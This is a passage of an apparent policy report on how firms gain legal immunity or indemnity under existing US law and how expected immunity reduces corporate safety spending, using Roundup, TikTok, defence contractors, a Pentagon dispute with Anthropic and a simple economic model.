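Japan got the most in return, even though it bargained after the accident. TEPCO still owed the full amount of the claims and could not pay it without public money, so the government could demand control of the company in exchange for rescuing it. If Japan had capped the company's liability in advance or cancelled the claims afterwards, it would have had much less bargaining power.

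## How can a firm be shielded without a new statute?

Legislatures voted for almost every protection described so far, but a president, a government department or a court can also shield a firm under existing laws. Bayer, the German company that owns the Roundup weedkiller brand, benefited from a presidential order in February 2026 and a Supreme Court ruling that June.

### What section 707 protects

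Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs. The President can require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before others, and can decide who gets scarce materials. Because a company that obeys may have to break contracts with other customers, Section 707 protects it from damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid.

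The standard case is a lawsuit over late delivery. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines because it put military work first, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 1976, accepting that informal pressure from officials could excuse a delay just as written orders could.

It is much less clear whether section 707 also blocks claims by people injured by a product. In the 1960s the government used the Act to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange for the war in Vietnam. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued, and the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them then asked the government to repay their costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, because section 707 gives a company a defence against liability and does not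 promise to reimburse it. The government had also argued that the section protects companies only from customers whose orders they had to delay, but the Court did not decide that point.

### The glyphosate order

Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and inherited lawsuits over glyphosate, for decades the active ingredient in Roundup. The plaintiffs say glyphosate gave them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. By February 2026 the settlements had passed $11 billion and tens of thousands of people were still suing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticides, has concluded since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan agree, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

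Bayer warned that it might stop making glyphosate and lobbied for protection. Georgia and North Dakota passed laws in 2025 that help pesticide makers whose labels match the EPA's. House Republicans put a similar provision into a spending bill, but negotiators dropped it.

President Donald Trump then used the Defense Production Act, signing an order on 18 February 2026, one day after Bayer proposed a $7.25 billion fund to settle current and future lymphoma claims. The order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026), contains his finding that the country needs glyphosate for its food supply and elemental phosphorus, from which glyphosate is made, for smoke devices, semiconductors and batteries. According to the order, a single domestic producer makes both and cannot meet demand. The order does not name the producer, which was widely understood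 to be Bayer.

Trump's order instructs the Secretary of Agriculture to ensure an adequate supply and to issue no rule that would put a domestic producer's "corporate viability" at risk. It also "confers all immunity provided for in section 707".

Lawyers disagreed about what this achieved. In Legal Planet's *More Pesticides Please!*, William Boyd, a law professor at UCLA, thought that Bayer would still face claims from past exposure but would have almost complete protection for anything it sold from then on.

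Thomas Gremillion of the Consumer Federation of America thought the immunity was very narrow. Gremillion (2026), in *The Round-Up Executive Order*, pointed out that a company can claim it only for complying with a government requirement, and a week after the executive order the government had not asked Bayer for any glyphosate. If the government ordered a national stockpile and Bayer neglected its other customers to fill it, section 707 would protect Bayer from those customers' claims. Gremillion expected the executive order to help Bayer mainly by reassuring investors and farmers.

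The wording of section 707 leaves unclear whether its immunity covers product liability, because it neither limits the immunity to contract claims nor mentions personal injury. Drugwatch, a website that works with plaintiffs' law firms, reported in late February that no court had directly decided the question. Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Chellie Pingree, a Democrat, introduced the No Immunity for Glyphosate Act to rule out such immunity.

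The narrow reading is more persuasive on the facts of this order. A President can confer only the immunity that the statute provides, and Bayer was already making glyphosate for profit before the order. A farmer who fell ill could argue that the injury resulted from Bayer's ordinary business. The clause on corporate viability does not help Bayer much, since it restricts the Secretary's rules and not what a jury may award. An instruction to produce a certain quantity would give Bayer a better argument, because the statute also covers acts that result "indirectly" from compliance. The question may not matter for years, because lymphoma can take a long time to develop after exposure.

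An earlier order shows that a company can benefit from the Act without winning immunity in court. In April 2020, as COVID-19 spread through meatpacking plants, Trump used the Act to tell the Department of Agriculture to keep them open. Gremillion notes that the order gave the federal government no power to override local health departments, but federal officials pressured them and the threat of closures subsided. A congressional investigation later found that lawyers at Tyson, one of the largest meatpackers, had drafted the order, and that at least 269 workers at five companies had died. When the families of dead workers sued, Tyson argued that it had been acting for the federal government. Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument in 2021 and 2022, finding that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed its work.

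### The Supreme Court ends most Roundup claims

Bayer did not need section 707 in the end. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for about twenty years, and he sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. Monsanto argued that his claim was preempted by FIFRA, the federal pesticide statute, which forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

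The Biden administration told the Supreme Court in 2022 that FIFRA did not block such claims. The Trump administration took the opposite view and urged the Court to hear Monsanto's appeal. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 for the company.

Hjelmaas explains the Supreme Court's reasoning in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The Court had already held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) that a state's injury law can count as a labelling requirement. A manufacturer must use the label the EPA approves and may not change it without permission. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, concluded that the approved label is itself the federal requirement, so a jury that punishes a company for omitting a cancer warning is imposing an additional one.

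Durnell replied that Missouri law and FIFRA both require adequate warnings. Kavanaugh thought this too general, because the EPA had looked at this risk and decided no warning was necessary. He considered *Bates* different because it concerned a claim about how well a pesticide worked, which the EPA does not review. Durnell also argued that regulators can be slow to react to new evidence and that lawsuits fill the gap. The majority considered the existing safeguards sufficient, since manufacturers must report problems, the EPA monitors products, and citizens can petition it.

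Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the relevant federal requirement is FIFRA's ban on misleading or inadequate labels, which still applies after approval. Under the statute, registering a pesticide is no defence to a FIFRA offence. She saw Missouri's rule as parallel to the federal ban, so a jury could enforce it. In her view, a verdict doesn't force a company to change its label, because the company can pay damages instead.

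The majority is more convincing about what a company may print, because Monsanto could not lawfully have added the warning on its own. The dissent is more convincing about incentives. A company in Monsanto's position can ask the EPA to approve a stronger warning, and the prospect of paying injured customers gives it a reason to ask, though a much weaker one after *Durnell*.

The ruling reversed the judgment in Durnell's favour and sent the case back to Missouri, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It also applies to every similar open case, because the Court was interpreting an existing law. People who settled earlier keep their money, but plaintiffs whose claims the ruling ends receive nothing, since FIFRA has no compensation fund.

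National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) lists design defects, manufacturing defects, negligent testing, fraud and broken warranties as claims that can still proceed. A plaintiff might argue, for example, that Monsanto should have tested the finished product and not only glyphosate. These claims are generally harder to win, and courts will have to decide which of them are really complaints about the label. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

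Kavanaugh does not mention the glyphosate order in his opinion, so the section 707 defence remains untested in the Supreme Court. The national-interest argument did not visibly contribute to Bayer's victory either. Bayer won because a federal agency had reviewed its label and a statute made that review binding on the states. AI developers have no comparable approval, which is one reason the industry is interested in a federal law that overrides state laws.

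### The TikTok letters

The executive branch can also protect a company by promising not to enforce a law. In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. From 19 January 2025, any company that distributed the app or hosted its data could owe up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of about $850 billion given TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before it took effect.

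Trump took office the next day, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and later extended the pause several times. He also told the Attorney General to write to the companies involved. Apple and Google returned TikTok to their app stores on 13 February, after receiving letters from Attorney General Pam Bondi. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also received letters. The letters became public in July 2025, after a software engineer sued to obtain them.

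In her letters, Bondi told the companies that they had not broken the law and faced no liability for carrying TikTok. Her reason was that Congress could not have meant to interfere with the President's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. She also declared that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims it might have had. The letters covered past conduct as well as conduct during the pause.

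An Attorney General probably cannot waive penalties for violations that have not yet happened. A later administration might try to collect them, since the government usually has five years to sue for penalties, but a court could well think it unfair to punish companies for relying on the letters. Nobody else was in a good position to challenge the letters, because Congress had let only the Attorney General enforce the law.

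An Attorney General can give up the government's own claims but not those of private people, so the letters would not have stopped a parent from suing over harm to a child. An Attorney General could use the same method to shield a firm from an AI safety law that only the Attorney General could enforce.

### The government contractor defence

Judges created another shield, which Congress had declined to enact. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned inside. His father sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

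In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal interests can displace state injury law when the government chose the design. A military designer has to trade safety against combat effectiveness, and the law already protects the government from suits over such policy judgements. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that allowing suits against the manufacturer instead would undermine that protection, because contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk.

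A contractor must meet three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Scalia included the last condition because a company could otherwise gain by keeping quiet about a risk.

Justice William Brennan complained in dissent that contractors had campaigned for such a defence and Congress had refused to grant it. He also feared that it would protect a careless design that an official had rubber-stamped. Lower courts have since required more than a rubber stamp, but they do not require the official to have proposed the design.

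The contractor defence can protect a firm from suits over products it made decades earlier. Some veterans fell ill only after the money from the 1984 Agent Orange settlement had run out, and they blamed the herbicide. A federal appeals court rejected their suits in 2008 because of the contractor defence, four decades after the companies had made the herbicide.

*Boyle* also casts doubt on the broad reading of section 707. The Defense Department gives roughly 300,000 orders a year a priority rating under the Defense Production Act. If filling a rated order protected the supplier from injury claims, most military contractors would already have had immunity with no duty to warn anyone, and the Court would have had little reason to create a defence with three conditions.

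### Indemnity under Public Law 85-804

Contractors can also ask the government to cover the damages. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorise defence-related agencies to make or change contracts without following the normal rules if this would help national defence. A 1971 executive order lets agencies use the law to promise unlimited indemnity against risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear in nature", and they have done so, including for missile work. The indemnity covers losses caused by ordinary carelessness, but not by wilful misconduct or bad faith among the company's senior managers.

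In 2012 an Oregon jury awarded $85 million to twelve National Guard soldiers who said that the contractor KBR had exposed them to a toxic chemical at a water plant in Iraq. KBR had an indemnity under the 1958 law and wanted the Army to pay. An appeals court set the award aside in 2015 because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over KBR.

The law also lets officials help a strategically important firm retroactively, but only with public money, and it does not cancel anyone's claim. If a loss threatens a contractor whose work is essential to national defence, an agency may change the contract in the contractor's favour and get nothing in return. In 1978 the Navy used this power to absorb part of the losses that General Dynamics and Litton had made on submarines and warships.

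### The Pentagon threatens Anthropic

In February 2026 the government considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to drop the restrictions. Otherwise the Pentagon might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Act to take the software on the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

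Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two orders the Pentagon might have issued. The first would have demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government would say that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would say that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government here. The second would have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like a new product, and a regulation under the Act normally lets a company refuse orders for things it does not supply. The government has rarely used its wider powers under the Act since the Korean War, so there is little case law on either demand.

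Anthropic did not give way, and the government cut it off instead of compelling it to comply. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged Hegseth's move in court.

Section 707 would have applied to an order to supply Claude, whether or not the Pentagon mentioned immunity. It would at least have protected Anthropic from claims by business customers whose service slowed down because the military came first. It is less clear whether it would have covered injuries. If the Pentagon had obtained Claude without the restrictions and an officer had used it to choose a target for a strike that killed aid workers, the workers' families might have sued Anthropic. The company would have argued that it supplied the model for that purpose only because the law forced it to. The families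 would have answered that the mistake came from the way Anthropic had trained Claude long before the order. On the narrow reading of section 707, the company's argument would have failed anyway.

Forced retraining would give Anthropic a stronger claim to immunity, because the order itself would have required the dangerous change. Such an order is also more likely to be unlawful, but section 707 protects a company that obeyed an order a court later strikes down. Anthropic might also have met the conditions of *Boyle* if the Pentagon had specified the change precisely and Anthropic had warned it of the risks. Neither defence would cover the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to everyone else.

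A developer that wants protection could ask for an order, as Tyson did in 2020. The Act does not require the company to be unwilling, so a friendly administration could order a model that the developer was happy to supply. If the model hurt someone, the developer could then plead section 707 as a defense. The defense might fail in court, but it would delay the victims' case and make the outcome less certain.

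### Has Congress renewed the Act?

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). On 3 December Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Congress used both kinds of bill for the Act's last extensions, so another short extension is likely.

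Section 707 has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. If the rest of the Act lapsed, companies that had obeyed earlier orders would keep their protection, but the President could not issue new orders.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031. It would also let the President use the power to compel companies only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He now needs only to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the normal market cannot meet the need without hardship. Trump made such a finding for glyphosate without relying on a declared emergency. Under the bill he would have had to declare one first, a modest obstacle because presidents have wide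 discretion to do so. The House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching version.

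## How does the prospect of immunity change what a firm spends on safety?

If a firm's managers believe that Congress or the President would cancel the lawsuits after a disaster, they have less reason to pay for precautions now. A simple model with invented figures shows how strong this effect of expected immunity could be, and how it compares with other influences on the firm's spending.

### A firm that expects to pay

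Suppose a firm sells a product that could cause a disaster that does $10 billion of harm to other people. The chance of the disaster is 10 percent if the firm spends nothing on safety, and every $100 million of safety spending removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The first $100 million cuts the chance to 3.7 percent, and the second cuts it to 1.4 percent. If x is safety spending in millions of dollars, the chance is p(x) = 0.10 × e^(−x/100).

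If the firm expects to pay for all the harm, it chooses x to minimise x + 10,000 × p(x), its safety budget plus its expected damages. Each extra $1 million spent on safety reduces expected damages by more than $1 million until the budget reaches about $230 million, where the chance of disaster is 1 percent. Because the firm bears every cost, this budget also minimises the combined cost to the firm and its potential victims. Economists call this the efficient level of care.

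Now suppose the managers think the government will give the firm immunity after the disaster with probability q. Expected damages fall to (1 − q) × 10,000 × p(x), so the firm spends less on safety.

| Expected chance of immunity (q) | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of disaster | Firm's expected cost ($ million) | Expected cost to firm and victims ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 1% | 330 | 330 |
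| 0.2 | 208 | 1.25% | 308 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 2% | 261 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 69 | 5% | 169 | 569 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |

A firm that expects to pay half of the harm lets the disaster become twice as likely, and one that expects to pay a fifth lets it become five times as likely. The combined cost rises little when q is low. At q = 0.2 the firm drops only the precautions that were barely worth their cost, which adds $3 million. At q = 0.8 it also drops precautions that prevented far more harm than they cost, which adds $239 million.

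These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the firm could escape liability by spending the $230 million that a court would consider reasonable. That remains its cheapest choice until q reaches about 0.63. Above that, the firm does better by being careless and hoping for immunity, so its spending drops suddenly to $130 million and the chance of disaster rises to 2.7 percent. Real courts judge care imprecisely, which would make the change more gradual. Even so, a modest expectation of immunity should reduce safety spending less under negligence than under strict liability.

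### Firms that could not pay anyway

Liability only partly deters a judgment-proof firm. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gave the standard analysis, in which someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. In the model, a firm with $2 billion of assets and no hope of immunity spends $69 million on safety, and the chance of disaster is 5 percent.

If that firm also thinks it has a 50% chance of immunity, it expects to pay half of $2 billion, or a tenth of the harm, and spends nothing on safety. Limited assets alone make the disaster five times as likely, a 50% chance of immunity alone makes it twice as likely, and the two together make it ten times as likely.

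Shavell also found that negligence rules keep firms careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. Under a negligence rule, a firm with $5 billion would spend the full $230 million, even though it could pay for only half the harm. But if it sees a 30 percent chance of immunity, its expected loss falls enough that carelessness becomes cheaper, and it spends only $125 million.

Shavell treated care as effort, which does not use up the firm's money. If care does cost money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, according to a later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm close to bankruptcy has an additional reason to spend, because it cannot lose money in a lawsuit that it has already spent on safety. In the model, this raises the $2 billion firm's spending only from $69 million to about $71 million.

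Firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also take on too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Expected immunity has the same effect. At q = 0.9, the firm in the model expects the product to cost it $100 million, so it would launch for a profit of $150 million before that cost, even though the expected cost to the firm and victims together is $1 billion.

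The judgment-proof problem affects AI companies unevenly. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes it as acute for AI legal services, because young companies with limited funds often provide them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay an unexpected $20 billion liability, while many frontier AI start-ups might go bankrupt. The figures for these developers date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since. For the richest developers, expected immunity could therefore weaken liability more than a shortage of assets does.

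### Why a surprise grant still matters

A grant of immunity that nobody foresaw comes too late to reduce the firm's $230 million of safety spending, but it can lead other firms to expect immunity too. If they had assumed that immunity was impossible and now put the chance at 20 percent, each cuts its safety spending from $230 million to $208 million, which raises its chance of causing a disaster from 1 to 1.25 percent. A second grant would probably make them think immunity even more likely.

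Governments have trouble preventing this even if they understand it. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why with the example of a flood plain. It is best if nobody builds houses there, but once people have, the best remaining option may be to protect the houses with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if a government is right to adopt it but would later want to abandon it.

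Liability for disasters can have the same problem. Before an accident, the government wants the firm to expect to pay. Afterwards, the threat can no longer prevent that accident, and enforcing it might bankrupt a company that supplies the army or runs hospital software. The government may then reasonably prefer to cancel the claims, and if a firm predicts this, it will spend less on safety. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even if officials are neither corrupt nor short-sighted, because nothing makes later officials consider how expectations of their decision influenced people earlier.

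The same article's second example, patents, suggests that governments can sometimes resist the temptation. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain if every company could copy it, but few people propose cancelling patents, because inventors would stop investing. Inventors apply for patents all the time, so the damage from breaking the promise would soon become obvious. After a rare disaster, legislators can more easily treat the case as unique, as the Senate Intelligence Committee did with the telephone companies.

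The flood plain comparison also assumes that the government's best option after the accident is to cancel the claims. If the government can pay the victims itself, or let the firm keep operating through bankruptcy, it has less reason to grant immunity.

### Should people expect relief when the law changes?

Legal scholars have studied a broader version of this question, who should bear the gains and losses when the law changes, under the name *legal transitions*. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Kaplow argued that uncertainty about future laws resembles uncertainty about prices or the weather, and that the market is usually better than the government at balancing protection with incentives. He was disagreeing with the once common view that the government should compensate or exempt people who had relied on the old rules.

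*Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) restates the argument with the example of flood relief. People who expect the government to pay for half of any flood damage ignore that half when they decide what to build. The same reasoning can support retroactive liability. If a product has always been dangerous but regulators have only just found out, a maker that expected to pay for the earlier harm would have had a reason to investigate sooner. Kaplow adds that people eventually stop believing a government that promises to refuse relief but keeps granting it.

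Kaplow argues that gains from legal change need the same analysis as losses. Retroactive immunity is a gain for the firm, so by this logic firms will anticipate it and adjust their behavior. This is harmful if the claims that the immunity cancels are sound, because firms that expect immunity will take less care. But if courts are blaming a safe product for illnesses it did not cause, a manufacturer that expects Congress to intervene will rightly keep making it.

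Kaplow's critics qualified this reasoning in ways that matter for immunity. Adler (2003), in *Legal Transitions*, lists several of these qualifications, including that private insurance may be unavailable, some laws work like contracts with the government, and politics may produce bad laws. Adler also doubts that economists can always rank two policies when one spares some people injuries and the other spares different people fines. The last column of the table above avoids this problem by treating a dollar of harm to a victim as equal to a dollar of the firm's spending.

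Logue (2003), in *Legal Transitions, Rational Expectations, and Legal Progress*, says that Kaplow's argument for retroactive law holds only if people can predict legal change reasonably well and the law tends to improve. Logue thinks both conditions are likely to hold when new science leads to stricter product liability. For immunity, the first condition probably holds for large companies, which employ lawyers and lobbyists to follow Congress. The second is more doubtful, since Congress's past grants of immunity depended heavily on political support.

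In a separate article on when legal rules should change, Shavell gives a reason for caution about retroactive liability. Society may gain little from making a firm adapt to new rules when it has already spent money complying with the old ones. This supports leniency towards firms that met the earlier standard, but not towards firms that ignored it.

### Large harms and indispensable firms

The model has so far assumed that q is the same for every accident, but q probably rises with the size of the harm. Governments rarely intervene in a $50 million lawsuit. According to Trout, though, a government cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Economists call the carelessness that comes from expecting such help *charity hazard*.

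Suppose a firm expects no immunity after a $2 billion disaster, a 50 percent chance of immunity after a $10 billion disaster, and a 95 percent chance after a $100 billion disaster. Suppose also that it is rich enough to pay the claims from any of them.

| Harm | Expected chance of immunity | Expected payment after the disaster | Efficient spending | Actual spending | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
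| $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion | $69 million | $69 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5 | $5 billion | $230 million | $161 million | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.95 | $5 billion | $461 million | $161 million | 2% |

The firm spends the same amount to prevent the $100 billion disaster as the $10 billion one, even though the larger disaster causes ten times as much harm. If it spent the efficient amount, the chance of the larger disaster would be 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent.

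This can also distort the choice between precautions. Suppose the firm can afford only one of two safety projects. The first removes a 1 percent chance of the $10 billion disaster, preventing $100 million of expected harm. The second removes a 0.2 percent chance of the $100 billion disaster, preventing $200 million. The firm would save $50 million in expected payments with the first project and only $10 million with the second, so it would choose the first, even though the second prevents twice as much expected harm.

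Firms can also try to raise q by becoming harder to replace. In the first table, a firm that raises q from 0 to 0.5 cuts its expected cost from $330 million to $261 million, so it would pay up to $69 million for the change. It might take on defence work, buy its only serious rival, or make it difficult for hospitals to switch suppliers. Defence work may be useful to the country, but the prospect of immunity gives the firm an extra reward for being irreplaceable.

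The firm gains more from each increase in q when q is already high. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 saves it about $11 million, while raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 saves $69 million. The savings grow because a firm that already expects protection has cut its safety budget, which makes it more likely to cause a disaster and need immunity.

Bank mergers offer some evidence that companies pay for this kind of status. Lenders who expect the government to rescue a bank have less reason to charge it more for taking risks, so the bank can borrow more cheaply. Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani's *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail* examines mergers from 1991 to 2004. It finds that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight deals that took them past $100 billion in assets, a size commonly associated with being too big to fail. Stock and bond markets also reacted positively to these deals. Some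 of the extra money may reflect savings the buyers expected from being larger, although there is no obvious reason for such savings to jump at that threshold.

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation among the main applications of Kydland and Prescott's idea. A government wants banks to believe it will let them fail, but in a crisis it fears the consequences of doing so. Immunity is more tempting than a bailout because rescuing a bank costs public money, which voters notice, while cancelling lawsuits costs the Treasury nothing at the time and leaves the victims to bear the loss.

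### Indemnity without a price

Indemnity is much better for victims than immunity, but its effect on how careful the firm is depends on what the government charges. Suppose the government promises to pay the whole $10 billion in return for a fixed fee of $100 million. The firm owes the same fee however careless it is, so it spends nothing on safety, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the same as with guaranteed immunity.

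If the fee instead equals the expected damages, it is $1 billion when the firm spends nothing on safety and $100 million when it spends $230 million. The firm chooses to spend $230 million, just as it would without the indemnity. Shavell's 1986 article proves both results for compulsory insurance. Firms take efficient care if the insurer can observe their care and adjust the price, and no care if they must buy full cover at a price that doesn't depend on their care. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) again found that compulsory insurance weakens incentives when insurers cannot observe care.

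Insurance of this kind can even make a judgment-proof firm more careless. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of insurance for a nuclear plant. Without the policy, it might pay for better training and more inspections to protect its $200 million. Once insured, it may do neither if they don't affect its premium.

Under the government's old nuclear indemnity, officials set a plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely (Trout, 2024). Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a risk-based fee for AI developers, which would require someone to estimate the risk of each new model.

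Private insurance does not solve the problem of expected immunity either. Immunity would protect the insurer from having to cover claims, so an insurer that expects it can charge a lower premium, and the firm has the same weak incentive to spend on safety.

### Where full liability asks too much

Liability can make a firm spend too much on safety, although the model treats full liability as ideal. Trout's 2025 article describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Suppose the firm in the model has $2 billion of assets and future profits worth $18 billion. If a $10 billion claim would destroy it, the owners stand to lose $20 billion, so they spend $300 million on safety instead of the efficient $230 million. An even chance of immunity would bring their spending back to the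 efficient level.

However, this requires unusual conditions. A firm with such good prospects could normally borrow money or sell shares to pay $10 billion and survive. It would go bankrupt only if investors panicked or could not judge its value. Evans and Gilpatric also found the opposite effect, in which a firm that mainly fears running out of money because of weak sales spends even less on safety than its limited assets would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, because they lose money and fear falling behind their rivals more than they fear a rare disaster.

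Another argument for relief is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their work. Suppose the product would earn the firm $300 million before safety costs and damages, and give customers a further $500 million in value that the firm cannot charge for. Under full liability, the firm expects to pay $330 million in safety costs and damages, so it abandons a product worth $800 million to society before those costs. An even chance of immunity reduces its expected cost to $261 million, so it goes ahead. But a subsidy of slightly more than $30 million would also keep the product on sale, without reducing the firm's spending on safety.

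The same reasoning can also count against immunity. Trout argues that competitors can copy much of a developer's safety research, so developers do too little of it even with full liability. If so, immunity would weaken an incentive that is already too small.

### What else makes a firm careful?

A firm has other reasons to avoid disasters, since it can lose customers, pay fines and have to repair its own property. If these losses total $2 billion and immunity does not remove them, the firm in the model spends $110 million at q = 0.9 instead of nothing, and the chance of disaster is 3.3 percent instead of 10 percent. If the losses reached $10 billion, the firm would spend $230 million even if it were certain of immunity.

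Customers punish some failures more reliably than others. Trout expects competition to make AI companies work hard on frequent, visible faults, such as chatbots that invent facts. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In the model, competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the supplier may invest too little because it receives only part of the value it creates. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which customers have little chance to learn about before they happen.

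Companies may also protect the reputation of their whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators realised that another accident at any plant could hurt all of them, and set up an institute to inspect one another. Trout considers the institute unusually successful but notes that the threat of tougher regulation helped keep it working.

Lawsuits can strengthen this pressure by revealing information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pushed them to settle. Immunity would have ended that source of information, so it may remove part of the reputational loss as well as the legal claims.

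Employees can put pressure on AI companies because skilled staff can easily move to a competitor, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so to support Altman, so the episode is weak evidence that staff would threaten to leave over safety.

Regulation could make expected immunity matter much less. If a regulator could require the firm to spend $230 million and check that it did, the firm's expectations about lawsuits would not change its precautions. Shavell notes that the regulator's understanding of the risk limits how well this works. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards increase investment, but that strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. A firm that can obtain immunity by appealing to the national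 interest may also be able to obtain lenient regulation, in which case liability and regulation would both restrain it less.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The model assumes that managers weigh small risks rationally, but Trout cites psychological research suggesting that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. Managers who do this would ignore a remote disaster whatever q was, so immunity would do little additional damage. The problem would then be relying on liability to prevent such disasters at all.

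The size of the effect depends on how well safety spending works. In the model, spending stops at q = 0.9 because the first few million dollars are not especially effective. If the chance of disaster is instead 0.10 ÷ (1 + x/20), which falls quickly at first and then slowly, a firm that expects to pay everything spends $121 million, and a firm with q = 0.9 still spends $25 million. Expected immunity then roughly triples the chance of disaster, from 1.4 to 4.5 percent, compared with a tenfold increase in the original model.

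The model also assumes that courts would make the firm pay for all the harm if the government did not intervene. But victims often cannot prove what caused their injuries. If they could recover only a quarter of their losses, a 60 percent chance of immunity would be enough to end the firm's safety spending, because incomplete recovery also multiplies with the other effects.

The most important assumption is that the government would protect a careless firm as readily as a careful one. Suppose a firm that could pay the full damages knew that immunity was available only to firms that had spent $230 million on safety. It would keep spending $230 million however likely immunity became. Whitehouse's reasonable belief test, which the Senate left out of the telephone law, would have been such a condition. The gun law's exception for companies that knowingly break sales or marketing laws comes closer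 to one.

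## What happened to safety when liability was removed?

In the model, only the firm reacts when it expects immunity, but customers can react too. A pilot who cannot sue the aircraft's manufacturer may check the weather more carefully, so removing liability can make customers more careful even as it makes manufacturers less careful. Economists have measured the net effect on safety in a few industries where the rules changed for some products or people but not others.

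### Old aircraft and their pilots

In the early 1990s thousands of small American planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying, and people could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. Cessna had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against the manufacturer once a plane with fewer than 20 seats was more than 18 years old. Each new part starts its own 18-year period, and people who were not on board can still sue. A typical manufacturer faced 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001.

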